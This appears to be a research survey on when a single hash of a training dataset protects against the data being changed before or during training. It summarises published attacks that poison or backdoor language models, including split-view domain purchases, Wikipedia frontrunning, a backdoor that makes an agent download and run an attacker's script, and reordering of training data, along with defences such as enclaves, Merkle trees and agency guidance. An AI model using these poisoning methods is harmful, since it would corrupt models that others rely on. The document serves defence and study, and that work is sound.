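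The paper also mentions a simpler attack on Sony's Google TV. Hobbyists rolled the device back to an older firmware version with a security flaw by swapping USB drives by hand during an update.

Mulliner and Michéle suggest copying the files first, then checking and installing the copy, which is also the remedy for a double fetch. This requires enough free space for the whole package, which cheap electronics often lack. A data loader that does the same needs room for only one record at a time.

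### From a television to a training cluster

Mulliner and Michéle expected their attack to work with any storage device that someone can imitate. They added that a drive with a capable enough processor could carry out the attack itself if someone modified its software. Remote training storage also answers the loader's requests through software that someone else may control. For example, NVIDIA (2026) describes using AIStore as a cache close to the GPUs, in front of existing cloud storage. Anyone who controlled such a cache could send X in place of C without touching the original file.

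Large training runs meet both of Mulliner and Michéle's conditions almost automatically. Fixed-length records keep the same layout when X replaces C, and a dataset bigger than memory pushes its own records out of the cache, so nobody has to add a padded file to clear it. NVIDIA's *Integrated Storage Stack for Training, Inference, and Transformations* (2021) notes that a model in training uses every item equally and in random order. The random order also makes it easier to tell checking from training, because a hashing program usually reads a file from beginning to end, while a loader jumps around in it.

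The comparison has limits, partly because the television read its files in a predictable order. In a training cluster, many machines may read the same file, repeat failed requests and fetch records in advance, and an engineer may start another hash halfway through the run. An attacker who counts reads could easily send X to the hashing program by mistake and reveal the attack. Also, changing a single word gave Mulliner and Michéle control of the television, but one false record among millions may have little effect on a model.

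Another difference is that Mulliner and Michéle wrote the app, so they could produce a valid copy of either version. If a training team encrypts and tags its records before uploading them, a dishonest host can't forge a valid record. It can only send old records, send the wrong genuine ones or refuse to answer.

But some storage systems need to read the data. AIStore can process records on the storage servers while it delivers them, for example to resize images, but it can't process records it can't decrypt. Processing also makes the bytes that reach the loader differ from the stored ones even without tampering, so a hash of the stored file can't confirm that they are correct. The team would need reference values for the processed records.

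Permissions and logs don't protect a team from a dishonest host, because the host enforces the permissions and writes the logs. An encrypted network connection doesn't either, because it protects the data only after it leaves the storage server. In the system by Chantasantitam and colleagues, the host's software saves the dataset to disk before the protected virtual machine reads it, so even the first read could return the wrong data. Their security model excludes denial of service, so a host can stop the run by not returning C, but the team will notice.

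### A trainer who wants to mislead a verifier

In all the cases so far, the training team is the victim and wants to find the change, but a dishonest trainer may be the one changing the data and want to hide it from someone else. Suppose a regulator has approved A to E, but the trainer wants to replace C with X, a book it has no licence for. The trainer can hash the approved file, report the matching hash, then make the swap and start training. It can also leave the file intact and write a loader that skips C or reads B ten times as often.

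The trainer has plenty of time to change the data after the check, because it can pause the run, swap the records and continue. It also runs the check itself, so it knows which read is the check.

Ordinary protections such as file permissions, encryption and logs don't help the verifier here, because the trainer sets the permissions, holds the encryption keys and can write a convincing log after the run has ended. A log is useful evidence only if someone else controls it or the trainer had to commit to its contents before knowing what the verifier would ask.

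A trusted execution environment removes some of these powers. If the verifier knows which software ran inside it, the trainer can't secretly use a loader that skips C. The trainer can still change what is on the disk, as a dishonest cloud host can, so Chantasantitam and colleagues use a single attacker model for both. One of their requirements is that a malicious prover can't produce a false attestation.

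Their model excludes physical attacks, such as tapping the connection between processor and memory or swapping one GPU for another. A customer renting machines from a large cloud company may accept that assumption, but it is harder for a regulator to do so when the trainer keeps the machines in its own building and has a reason to cheat.

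## Is there evidence that such changes are feasible and harmful?

Researchers have shown in separate experiments that an outsider can change a dataset between its curation and its use, and that a few hundred altered records can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model. Nobody seems to have publicly documented a real training run in which someone altered the records on disk after the check.

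### Datasets published as lists of web addresses

The best measurements come from datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses of about 400 million images, with a caption for each. The publisher collected the images when it compiled the list, but anyone training on them has to fetch them from the original websites, perhaps years later. This is the same gap that exists for files on a disk, but it lasts much longer, and anyone who controls one of the websites can exploit it by changing the images there.

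In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) studied ten datasets of this kind. In their "split-view" attack, someone buys an expired domain and can then return any picture at the old address. The buyer doesn't need to know when people will download the dataset, because every later download gets the new picture. The captions don't change, because they are part of the published list.

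In May and August 2022, researchers used two data centres to look up every domain in each image dataset, and checked the prices of those that had expired. By spending $1,000 on expired domains, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images, depending on the dataset. At 2023 prices, control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, cost no more than $60 a year.

New datasets were also vulnerable. COYO-700M was released while the paper was being written, and on that day $1,000 would already have bought enough expired domains to control 0.1% of its images. Compiling the list of images had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the domains added early on to expire.

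They also checked whether people still downloaded these datasets. They bought six expired domains for each one and logged the requests. To avoid counting ordinary web crawlers, they counted a download only if a single internet address had requested at least 90% of the dataset's images on those domains. Over six months, they saw more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. (Their server returned only "not found" errors, so nobody trained on altered images.)

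To measure the effect of such changes, researchers replaced images in their own copy of LAION-400M and used it to train a model that matches pictures with text. For each of ten target words, such as "apple", they replaced 1,000 images with that word in the caption (0.00025% of the dataset) with the same unrelated picture. For 60% of the targets, the model classified the picture as the target word. In a second test, they tried to make harmless pictures trigger an image generator's filter for unsafe content, and succeeded with 90% of them.

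### Missing hashes

Eight of the ten datasets had no cryptographic hashes of the images. The other two, both collections of faces, had hashes but no official download program. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular unofficial programs for each and found only one per dataset that could check the hashes. Three of the LAION datasets had hashes of the address and caption but not of the image. OLMo-core's fingerprint similarly leaves out the tokens.

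After the researchers contacted the publishers, six of the datasets' publishers added SHA-256 hashes. The researchers also gave img2dataset, the most popular program for downloading such datasets, an option to check these hashes. Turning it on prevents the split-view attack.

But checking hashes can discard a lot of data. CC-3M, one of the six, originally had 3.3 million images. In 2023, 2.9 million of them were still online, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Websites routinely re-encode, resize and crop images, which changes the hash just as an attack would.

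The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked this protection, and that publishers had a reason to omit it, since adding hashes to CC-3M cuts the dataset to a third of its size. According to the paper, LAION-400M's publishers made the hashes optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

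This trade-off mostly disappears once the data is on a team's own disk. Nobody should be re-encoding images there, so the team loses almost nothing by rejecting records whose hashes don't match, and any mismatch is worth investigating. The main drawback is the time it takes to compute the hashes.

Dataset publishers seem to have adopted hashes unevenly since then. Three large datasets released in 2023, after the paper first appeared, still had no hashes. In 2026, the publishers of SonoCorpus, a collection of ultrasound images described in *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026), released a list of MD5 hashes so that people who get the images from the original sources can verify their copies. MD5 is good enough for finding damaged files, but an attacker can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, so someone who contributed an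 image could have prepared a second version to swap in later.

### Timing an edit

Carlini and colleagues call their other attack "frontrunning". Developers of language models usually train on published snapshots of Wikipedia instead of the live site. Volunteers revert most vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot keeps whatever text was there when the snapshot program read the page. An attacker's false edit therefore only has to last until that moment.

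The moment is easy to predict. The program starts on the 1st and 20th of each month and goes through the articles in a fixed order at a steady pace. If t₀ is the time at which the current snapshot starts and s₀ the time at which the previous one did, and the program read article i at time sᵢ last time, it will read the article again at about

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (sᵢ − s₀).

Most predictions were accurate to within about half an hour. Allowing for how quickly volunteers revert edits, the researchers estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles with one attempt at each. For the other languages tested, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers calculated these figures without editing any articles, and they expected Wikipedia's limits on editing to keep a real attacker well below them.

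A hash doesn't help against frontrunning, because the publisher computes it from a snapshot that already contains the false edit. The paper suggests holding each snapshot for a day and applying trusted corrections before releasing it. On English Wikipedia, volunteers revert about 50% of vandalism within five minutes and 90% within a day. The paper also suggests reading the articles in random order.

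A training run that saves its reading order to disk may be just as predictable as a Wikipedia snapshot.

### How few altered records are enough

Many of these experiments plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch to find out how many poisoned documents it takes to plant one. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and were trained on datasets of 6 billion to 260 billion tokens.

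Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The aim was to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The attack worked at every model size with 250 such documents but not with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this didn't protect them.

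The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. At two bytes per token, that is about 840 kilobytes in a 520-gigabyte file.

In these runs, the dataset contained the poison from the beginning. Another of their experiments is closer to a change during training. They resumed training Pythia, a public model with 6.9 billion parameters, from the halfway point of its original training and mixed in documents that taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The backdoor's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned documents the model had seen, rather than on their share of the data.

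The backdoor slowly weakened when training continued on clean data alone. An attacker who alters records near the end of a training run would leave less time for it to weaken.

Experiments on fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that turns a language model into an assistant, gave similar results. The backdoor in these experiments made the model comply with harmful requests. The number of poisoned examples needed changed little when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000.

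A model that writes gibberish is not very useful to most attackers, and Souly and colleagues didn't test whether their pretraining backdoors survive fine-tuning. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a more dangerous backdoor, meant to make an AI agent download and run the attacker's script. They trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, then trained them further on clean data to carry out tasks by running commands on a computer.

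The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the web text. When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic", which can occur naturally, the largest model produced the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, did so on 13.1%. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so on only 10.5%.

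This took far more than 250 documents. A poisoning rate of 0.1% is about half a million documents in their setup. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts, in a single training run. So a few hundred altered records are enough for a simple backdoor, but a reliable backdoor in an agent may need many more.

Someone who can write to the disk can use a script to overwrite half a million records almost as easily as 250, although the larger change is more likely to show up in logs or spot checks.

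Testing the finished model may not reveal the change either. After pretraining, the poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

### Why it helps to come after the filter

Developers filter web text heavily before training, and an attacker who posts poison on the web loses most of it along the way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much. They looked at comment sections, where anyone can add text to someone else's page. About 3.4% of pages in a large web crawl had comments. Of the comments they inserted into copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text. Only 5.5% of those then passed the filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page reaches the final dataset is therefore

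0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages (the paper gives a range of 100,000 to 1 million). An attacker who replaces records after the filter has run needs to replace only 250.

The filters in this test removed pages that were repetitive, badly written or not in English, and weren't designed to detect poison. Ordinary comments passed only slightly more often, at 7.2%. To get through such filters, an attacker still has to write something that looks like normal text. If the attacker changes the data after filtering, even Souly and colleagues' random tokens would reach the model.

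This advantage is smaller for poison that reads like ordinary writing. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, the most successful documents stated the malicious rule in prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. With the file-path trigger, these documents achieved the 92.7% success rate, compared with 3.2% for documents that imitated conversations with an agent. A filter might well let the prose documents through at the check, in which case the attacker wouldn't need the gap.

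Graf and colleagues also trained models on poisoned comments that favoured one company over a competitor. The models shifted towards the favoured company, but the larger ones kept less of the effect after fine-tuning on clean data. The smallest, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40%, and one with 709 million kept less than 15%. Hu and colleagues instead found that larger models were more vulnerable. Graf's group planted a mild preference and Hu's planted a fixed command, so there may be no general rule about size.

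### Records that look harmless on their own

Poison can also be impossible to spot by reading it. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a small language model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. When the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model on them, it never answered in German.

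They then added 100,000 similar lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction. After training on the mixture, the new copy answered in German on 72% of the prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others. Training for just as long on the 5,000 lists alone had no such effect, so the extra training steps don't explain the German answers.

The proposed explanation is that with only the poisoned lists, the model can't separate the effect of the name from the effect of the task, because the two always occur together. It mostly attributes the German to the task, and nothing carries over to normal conversation. The clean lists show the same task without the German, which leaves the name as the explanation. A simplified statistical model gives the share of the behaviour that carries over as

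L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qm)),

where p is the number of poisoned examples, m is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity between the two kinds, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c express how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task and to the name. With the paper's illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, and with p = 5,000 and q = 1, L is about 3% without clean examples and 76% with 100,000 of them. This is close to the measured 0% and 72%, but the formula is only a rough account. For instance, it can't explain why one of the models learned the German from 50,000 poisoned lists with no clean ones.

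The effect also appeared with data other than number lists. A set of 600 old-fashioned bird names had little influence alone, but with 20,000 modern ones added, the model answered in a 19th-century style on 71.9% of prompts that mentioned Michael. In a test with examples of cheating on tasks, adding clean examples raised the rate of misaligned answers from 6.7% to 15.7% when the model received the instruction that had accompanied the cheating.

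The experiments used two small language models and an image classifier. The clean data usually had to resemble the poison closely, and the German disappeared when the researchers replaced the clean number lists with general instructions.

If someone swaps such records in after the check, scanning the files again won't detect them, because the scanner would find only numbers, but hashing the files again would reveal the change. Training a test model on the suspicious records alone could also wrongly suggest that they are safe. In principle, an attacker could leave the poisoned records in place during an audit and add only the harmless-looking ones afterward.

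### Changing only the order

An attacker may not need to alter any record. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) damaged models by changing the order in which the models received correct, unmodified data. The paper lists the disk, the operating system and the software that manages distributed storage among the places where an attacker could do this.

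Order matters because a model learns in small steps. Each batch j produces a gradient gⱼ, which indicates how to change the model's weights θ to reduce its errors on that batch. The training program moves the weights a short distance η in that direction, so the next batch meets a slightly different model. After one pass over the data, the weights are approximately

θ_end ≈ θ_start − η Σ gⱼ + η² Σ Gⱼgₖ.

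The first sum is the same whatever order the batches come in. The second runs over all pairs in which batch k came before batch j, and Gⱼ describes how batch j's gradient changes as the weights move. An attacker who controls the order controls the second sum. Each pair contributes little, but there are many pairs.

In the tests, the attacker watched the first epoch and used the data to train their own small model, which estimated how difficult each record was. From the second epoch on, the attacker sorted the data by difficulty. Rearranging whole batches lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, from 90.5% to about 79%, but had almost no effect on a classifier of news articles. Regrouping individual records into new batches did much more damage, reducing the image classifiers to roughly random guessing and the news classifier from 90.9% to as low as 56.5%. In a separate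 test, a single badly ordered epoch set an image classifier back by more than 90 epochs.

Shumailov and colleagues also planted backdoors using only genuine images. They searched for batches of these images whose gradients resembled those of poisoned images, then trained the model on those batches. In the best case, when the attacker could see the model, the trigger worked 91% of the time, compared with 99% for ordinary poisoning. A different trigger, nine white lines, worked on only about 20% to 40% of images. This attack does more than reorder the data, since it has to repeat some records and leave out others.

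Later results are more modest. Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, moved 100 of 60,000 images of handwritten digits to the beginning of training. After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04% instead of 95.93%. They ran each setting only once, and moving 50 images did less damage than moving 20, so some of the difference may be chance. The analysis in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) suggests that reordering is unlikely to work as a way to steer training towards a particular set of final weights.

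It is also unclear how well these attacks would work on large language models. These models are often trained on most of their data only once, so an attacker who spends the first epoch watching would start too late, unless they had copied the dataset beforehand. They would also have to estimate the difficulty of a huge number of records.

### Known attacks

None of the research and security notices described so far documents anyone changing training data on disk between a check and its use in a real run. The tampering ByteDance alleges against its former intern involved code.

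Carlini and colleagues searched for real split-view attacks by looking for domains that had changed owners and now returned different images. In CC-3M, they found one such domain, which belonged to a domain reseller and showed advertisements. In LAION-400M, about 183 million images had changed by August 2022, but none of the several thousand domains they sampled looked malicious.

Outsiders can check a public image dataset for changes because the addresses are public and anyone can download the images again. They can't inspect the disks where a company stores its training data. The company may also miss a change if it hashed the data only once, or if the attacker put the original records back. The lack of known cases is therefore weak evidence that attackers don't alter stored training data.

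None of these experiments tested the full sequence of verifying a dataset, changing its files during training and measuring what the model learned. Carlini and colleagues edited their own copy of the dataset before training on it, and Hu and colleagues also added their poison in advance. In the Pythia experiment, the researchers added the poison halfway through training, but they put it into the batches themselves and had no check to get past. Mulliner and Michéle did get past a check by changing what a storage device returned, but their target was a television.

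## When is a single hash before training enough?

A single hash is enough if every record stays the same from when the hashing program reads it until the training program last reads it. It is also enough if records can change but someone would certainly notice before anyone relies on the model. The team that hashed a million documents on Monday met neither condition, because it left them on a storage server that other people could write to.

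For a single hash before training to be enough, the records must stay unchanged from the hash until the last read, because later epochs may fetch a record from the disk again. The index and the saved reading order must also stay unchanged. This applies to the bytes that the storage returns as well as to the stored files.

Detecting a change is less useful than preventing it, because a team alerted on day nine of a ten-day run has to go back to a copy of the model saved before the change or start again. An alarm also helps only the people who receive it, so if the trainer is the one altering the data, a regulator needs evidence that the trainer can't suppress.

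### Hashing a copy in protected memory

The most direct way to meet the condition is to copy the whole dataset into memory that the attacker can't write to, hash the copy and train on it. If the team trusts its training machine and worries only about the storage server, the training program's ordinary private memory is enough. If the attacker controls the training machine, the copy has to be inside a trusted execution environment.

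Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, built a system for the second case. It lets a developer prove facts about a model, such as which dataset it learned from, to a regulator or customer who doesn't trust the developer. Laminator runs PyTorch in an SGX enclave, a trusted execution environment on Intel processors that protects a single program. It handles data as follows:

1. The training program asks to open a file.
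2. Laminator's replacement for Python's `open` function reads the file into the enclave's memory and hashes the bytes as it reads them.
3. PyTorch trains on the copy in memory, in whatever order it likes.
4. After training, the enclave signs a statement that contains the hashes of the dataset, the training settings, the model's architecture and the finished model.

If someone changes the file before or during step 2, the signed hash differs from the hash of the approved dataset, so the verifier rejects the statement. The developer can't secretly alter the `open` function either, because the hardware's signature also covers a hash of the enclave's code.

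Hashing a dataset once before training adds almost no time. The largest dataset in the tests was 100 megabytes of face images. Hashing it took 1.1 seconds, and training the smaller of two models on it took more than five hours. The highest total overhead for any training run was 0.32%, for a tiny model that trained in about a second. Hashing speed wouldn't be an obstacle for larger datasets either, since 800 gigabytes would take less than half an hour at the rate Laminator reached on a file of movie reviews, about 500 megabytes per second.

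When a dataset doesn't fit in memory, the program has to reread data from a disk that the attacker controls, and the original hash no longer covers what it reads. The Pile is 8,000 times the size of those face images and more than six times the 128 gigabytes of memory in the virtual machine that Chantasantitam and colleagues used. They cite limited memory as one reason Laminator doesn't scale to large language models. Another is that Laminator keeps all computation inside the SGX enclave, which rules out GPUs.

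At two bytes per token, 128 gigabytes of memory would hold 64 billion tokens if it held nothing else. The smallest datasets in the poisoning experiments by Souly's group, at 6 billion tokens, would fit easily, but the largest, at 260 billion, would not. Most fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than either, so a single hash may be enough for fine-tuning even when it isn't enough for pretraining.

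A run on many machines could in principle divide the dataset among them. Eight machines with 128 gigabytes of memory each could hold 100 gigabytes of the Pile apiece, and each could hash its own part. But the dataset would take up most of the memory on all eight, and the team would need a reference value for every part. Each machine would also have access only to its own records, unless the machines exchanged records over protected connections.

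Laminator can partly avoid the memory limit by checking each file's hash against a manifest, a list of the expected hashes. One short measurement then represents a whole directory, without all the files being in memory at once. For a directory of separate images, the program can load an image, check it, drop it and check it again the next time it opens it. The program therefore measures the data at every read instead of hashing it once before training. This works only if the files are small. If all the tokens are in one 800-gigabyte file, the program has to load the whole file to check any part of it.

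### Benchmark data in an enclave

Tests of finished models raise the same problem on a smaller scale. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) wanted to let an auditor prove that a model's score came from a particular set of test questions, without showing the model's developer the questions.

In this design, the enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys and proves that it is running the expected software. The auditor encrypts the test questions and the scoring program with the public key and sends them to the enclave, and the developer does the same with the model. The enclave decrypts everything in its own memory, runs the test and signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the questions and the scoring program to the result.

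The enclave has no permanent storage, so the host can't alter a stored copy there between the hash and the test. If the host changes the encrypted data on its way in, decryption fails. The host also can't substitute a version of the questions from an earlier session, because the auditor encrypted that version for a different key.

The prototype ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Producing 100,000 tokens cost $0.12 on a GPU, $2.61 on ordinary processors (about 22 times as much), and $5.80 on the same number of processor cores in the enclave (more than double again). Schnabl and colleagues expect GPUs that support protected computing to reduce this overhead. They note that the approach suits small, hand-made datasets. A few hundred test questions fit in almost any memory, so a single hash works well for them.

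### Snapshots, versions and content addresses

If a dataset has to stay on disk, the team can try to make the stored copy unchangeable. One way is to take a snapshot, which is a copy of the files at one moment that later changes to the originals don't affect. Some cloud storage keeps every version of an object, so a program can still read version 3 after someone uploads version 4. LakeFS, which *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes as a version control system for data, lets training programs refer to a specific version of a whole dataset.

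Snapshots protect against some of the attackers described earlier. Suppose the team takes a snapshot on Monday, hashes it and trains from it. If an outsider with a stolen password replaces a document in the original folder on Tuesday, the change doesn't affect the training run. Snapshots also protect against accidents, such as a colleague fixing an encoding error halfway through training.

The team has to take the snapshot before computing the hash. If it hashes the original folder first and takes the snapshot an hour later, someone can change a document in between, and the snapshot will preserve the change. The team also has to freeze the files that the loader actually reads. A snapshot of the text doesn't protect the token file made from it, and a snapshot on the storage server doesn't protect a local copy on the training machine.

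But a snapshot stays frozen only as long as the storage software enforces it. An administrator can delete the snapshot and create another with the same name. An attacker who gets past the storage system's login, as the flaws in AIStore allowed, may be able to do the same. A dishonest cloud provider can label any bytes "version 3". The team no longer has to trust everyone with write access, which is a real improvement, but it still has to trust whoever runs the storage.

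Content-addressed storage seems to avoid this because it names each piece of data by its hash, and programs use that name to retrieve it. If someone changes the data, its hash changes, so the new version gets a new name and the old name still refers to the old data.

Content addresses give the loader a convenient reference hash for each object, but they protect against changed data only if the loader checks the bytes against them. Suppose the loader requests the object with hash h and receives the bytes b. If it trains on b without checking, it relies on the storage to have sent the right object. If it first checks that H(b) = h, it doesn't have to rely on the storage, but it then hashes the data at every read.

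Such storage gives a regulator even less assurance when the trainer runs it. An independent company could keep the snapshot instead and confirm that nobody changed it, but the regulator would still need evidence that the training program read from that snapshot rather than another disk.

### Proving that nobody wrote to the data

Another approach is to leave the data writable but keep a trustworthy record of the last change. If the record shows no writes to the dataset since Monday's check, Monday's hash still applies.

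De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues developed this method for small embedded devices, where hashing often enough to catch self-deleting malware takes too much computation. Their system, RATA, instead adds a small circuit that monitors the device's memory.

The circuit monitors the electrical signals that show when the processor writes to memory and at what address. It does the same for the controller that moves data without the processor's help. Whenever either writes to the protected region, the circuit stores the current time in a field, here called T. Software can read T, but any attempt to change it resets the device.

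T is itself inside the protected region, so when the device computes its token over that region, the token covers T as well. The verifier picks a starting time t₀ and accepts the answer only if

token = the value expected for the approved contents and the reported T, and

T < t₀.

The first condition shows that the contents are correct now and that nobody altered T on its way to the verifier. The second shows that the last write came before t₀. Together they imply that the contents have been correct since t₀. Malware that restores the original contents would still be detected, because restoring them is also a write. In the earlier example, an attacker swapped a record on day 3 and put it back on day 7. A hash of the files after training would match, but T would show the write on day 7.

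Many cheap devices have no reliable clock, so a second version of RATA stores the verifier's challenges instead of times. After a write, the circuit stores the challenge from the verifier's next request in the field. If the field still holds an old challenge at a later check, nobody has written to the memory since the verifier sent that challenge. The device has to confirm that each request comes from the verifier. Otherwise, an attacker could alter the memory and then send a request with the old challenge, which the circuit would store.

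RATA also adds little overhead. The version with a clock increases the processor's logic by about 1.4% over the unmodified design, including the attestation hardware it builds on. RATA can even save time, because a verifier that already knows the contents only has to check the 32-byte field in the clockless version. For 4 kilobytes of memory, this takes about a tenth as long as hashing everything. The saving grows with the size of the memory, so it would be very large for an 800-gigabyte dataset.

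The method depends on features of small devices that disk arrays lack. The devices in the paper can address about 64 kilobytes of memory, and every write passes through one of two components on a single chip, where one circuit can monitor it. Writes to a disk array may come from hundreds of machines. Each drive has its own processor, which moves data around internally, and someone can remove a drive and edit it on another computer. A trustworthy record would need a trusted circuit in every drive and a way to combine their reports.

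Even that wouldn't be enough. The small devices run their programs directly from the memory that the circuit monitors, so the measured bytes are the ones in use. Training data travels from the drive through a storage server and a network, and any of these can substitute other bytes without writing to the drive. RATA also covers only program memory, not the data a program works on, and its security proof assumes the attacker can't alter the hardware.

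File systems record when each file was last modified, but this doesn't offer the same protection. A user who can write to a file can usually set its modification time to any value, so an attacker who swaps a document can restore the earlier date. Modification times are still useful for finding accidental changes.

### Pipelines that check before loading

Several proposed systems for securing machine learning pipelines rely mainly on checks before training. *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*, by Stokes, England and Kane, describes one in which the dataset's creator publishes a signed manifest. The manifest contains hashes of the data and labels, and for large files it can contain a separate hash for each fixed-length chunk. The signature stops an attacker from replacing both the data and the manifest, since the attacker can't sign the new manifest.

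Verifying a dataset once before training is reasonable if the files are on a disk that only the training program can reach, or if the program loads them into memory as it verifies them. Stokes and colleagues write that a team can verify its datasets once before training in most cases, and continuously if they arrive from a streaming service. But a file on a shared disk can also change during a run, so whether the data arrives as a stream is a poor guide to which approach is needed.

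*Poisoned Acoustics* illustrates how much changing a few bytes after the check can affect a model. The paper trains a model on about 9,600 traffic recordings to recognise vehicles by sound. Changing 48 labels from "truck" to "car" made the model classify 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6% because trucks make up less than 3% of the recordings.

In the proposed defence, each stage of the pipeline signs its output, and the trainer checks the top value of a hash tree before loading any data. For each recording i, the tree contains the value

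ℓᵢ = H(idᵢ ‖ yᵢ ‖ aᵢ ‖ sᵢ),

where idᵢ identifies the recording, yᵢ is its label, aᵢ is the hash of the audio file and sᵢ is the hash of the spectrogram, the picture of the sound that the model learns from. If all the values lead to the correct top value, the trainer knows that the labels and hashes are the approved ones.

How much this check proves about the files depends on where the trainer gets aᵢ and sᵢ. If the trainer computes them from the files, the check covers the files as they were at that moment. If it takes them from a stored list, the check covers only the list, and someone could already have replaced the spectrograms. The paper doesn't make clear which the trainer does. In either case, a program that reopens the label file after the check could read 48 different labels. The simplest remedy here is to keep the checked labels in memory, since 9,600 labels take up very little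 space, and the spectrograms too if they fit.

Atlas, a system by Spoczynski and colleagues, covers a model from data preparation to deployment. Software on the training platform hashes every dataset, model and program that enters or leaves each stage, and compares the inputs with reference values in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Each stage runs inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a record of the inputs, the outputs and the software that ran. Each record includes the hashes of the earlier ones, so a customer can trace a model back to its original data.

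The signed record shows which dataset the platform presented at the start of training and which software then ran. It also reveals changes made to a dataset between two stages, because the next stage will compute a different hash. It doesn't show whether the training program received the same bytes throughout the stage, and *Atlas* doesn't describe rehashing individual training records as the program reads them. Atlas is meant to guard against dishonest employees of the cloud provider, among others. Such an employee could let the platform hash the approved dataset and then swap a document on the disk, and the signed record would still list the approved hash.

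Atlas monitors the pipeline while it runs. Its prototype relies on Kubeflow, a program that manages machine learning jobs, to report events such as a new output file or a change of settings. Editing the disk directly wouldn't necessarily cause such an event.

The prototype also keeps a record of the items it has already verified, which cut verification time by up to half. Checking a recorded item took nearly the same time however much data there was. Such a check can't involve reading all the data again, so it relies on the data not having changed since the previous check. Spoczynski and colleagues let each organisation decide how often to verify, but suggest full checks at critical stages and lighter ones in between.

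The gap would probably be easy to close for the paper's two examples, which both fine-tune fairly small language models. Datasets for such jobs usually fit in memory, so the protected environment could load the data once and hash the loaded copy, as Laminator does. Spoczynski and colleagues describe Laminator as complementary to Atlas and mention combining the two, though to prove facts about the model rather than to close this gap. With a dataset the size of the Pile, the combination would run into the same memory limit.

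### What government agencies recommend

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency (NSA) published guidance on protecting AI data together with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) encourages defence companies, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, to review it. NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025) recommends checks at these points:

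| When | What to do |
|---|---|
| Download | Check each item's hash and discard items that don't match |
| Taking data in | Look for malicious or inaccurate material, then sign the dataset |
| Storage and transfer | Use hashes to detect changes |
| Revision | Have the person who made the change sign it |
| Access for a training run | Verify the database's certificate, and stop the training if it fails |

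If the certificate check fails, the agencies also recommend a full audit of the database to find out what changed. They advise keeping the data, where feasible, in a signed database that only allows additions. A team that resizes an image permanently, for example, should store the result as a new entry and leave the original unchanged.

The guidance comes close to stating when a single hash is enough. It tells organisations that use other people's data to make sure the data is sound when it arrives and nobody can compromise it afterwards. An append-only database is one way to meet the second requirement, but as with a snapshot, the organisation has to trust whoever runs it.

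The guidance's instruction about training runs doesn't specify what the database's certificate covers. If it covers a hash of all the records, verifying it properly means reading and hashing the whole database. If it covers only a list of hashes, someone may have changed the records without changing the list. The guidance also doesn't specify whether to repeat the check during a run, though "accessed for a training run" most naturally means once, at the start.

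Many training programs also don't read from such a database directly. A team could verify the certificate on Monday, export the records to a token file on a shared disk and train from that file for a month. The recommended certificate check wouldn't detect a change to the token file.

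## How does a Merkle tree check data at every read?

The machine has to check the data at every read from disk to catch a change to a token file in the middle of a run. Checking one record against a single hash of the file would mean hashing all 800 gigabytes again. A Merkle tree is a tree of hashes whose top value, the root hash, depends on every block of the data. It lets a program check one block using only that block and a few stored hashes.

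### Checking one block out of eight

Suppose a file has eight blocks, numbered 0 to 7. The team hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one value is left. For the first two blocks, the rule is

h₀₁ = H(h₀ ‖ h₁).

To do this by hand, replace H with a toy rule that combines a left value a and a right value b into the last two digits of 3a + 7b. If the eight blocks have the hashes in the bottom row, the tree looks like this:

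| Level | Values |
|---|---|
| Root | 91 |
| Groups of four | 66, 99 |
| Pairs | 51, 59, 29, 16 |
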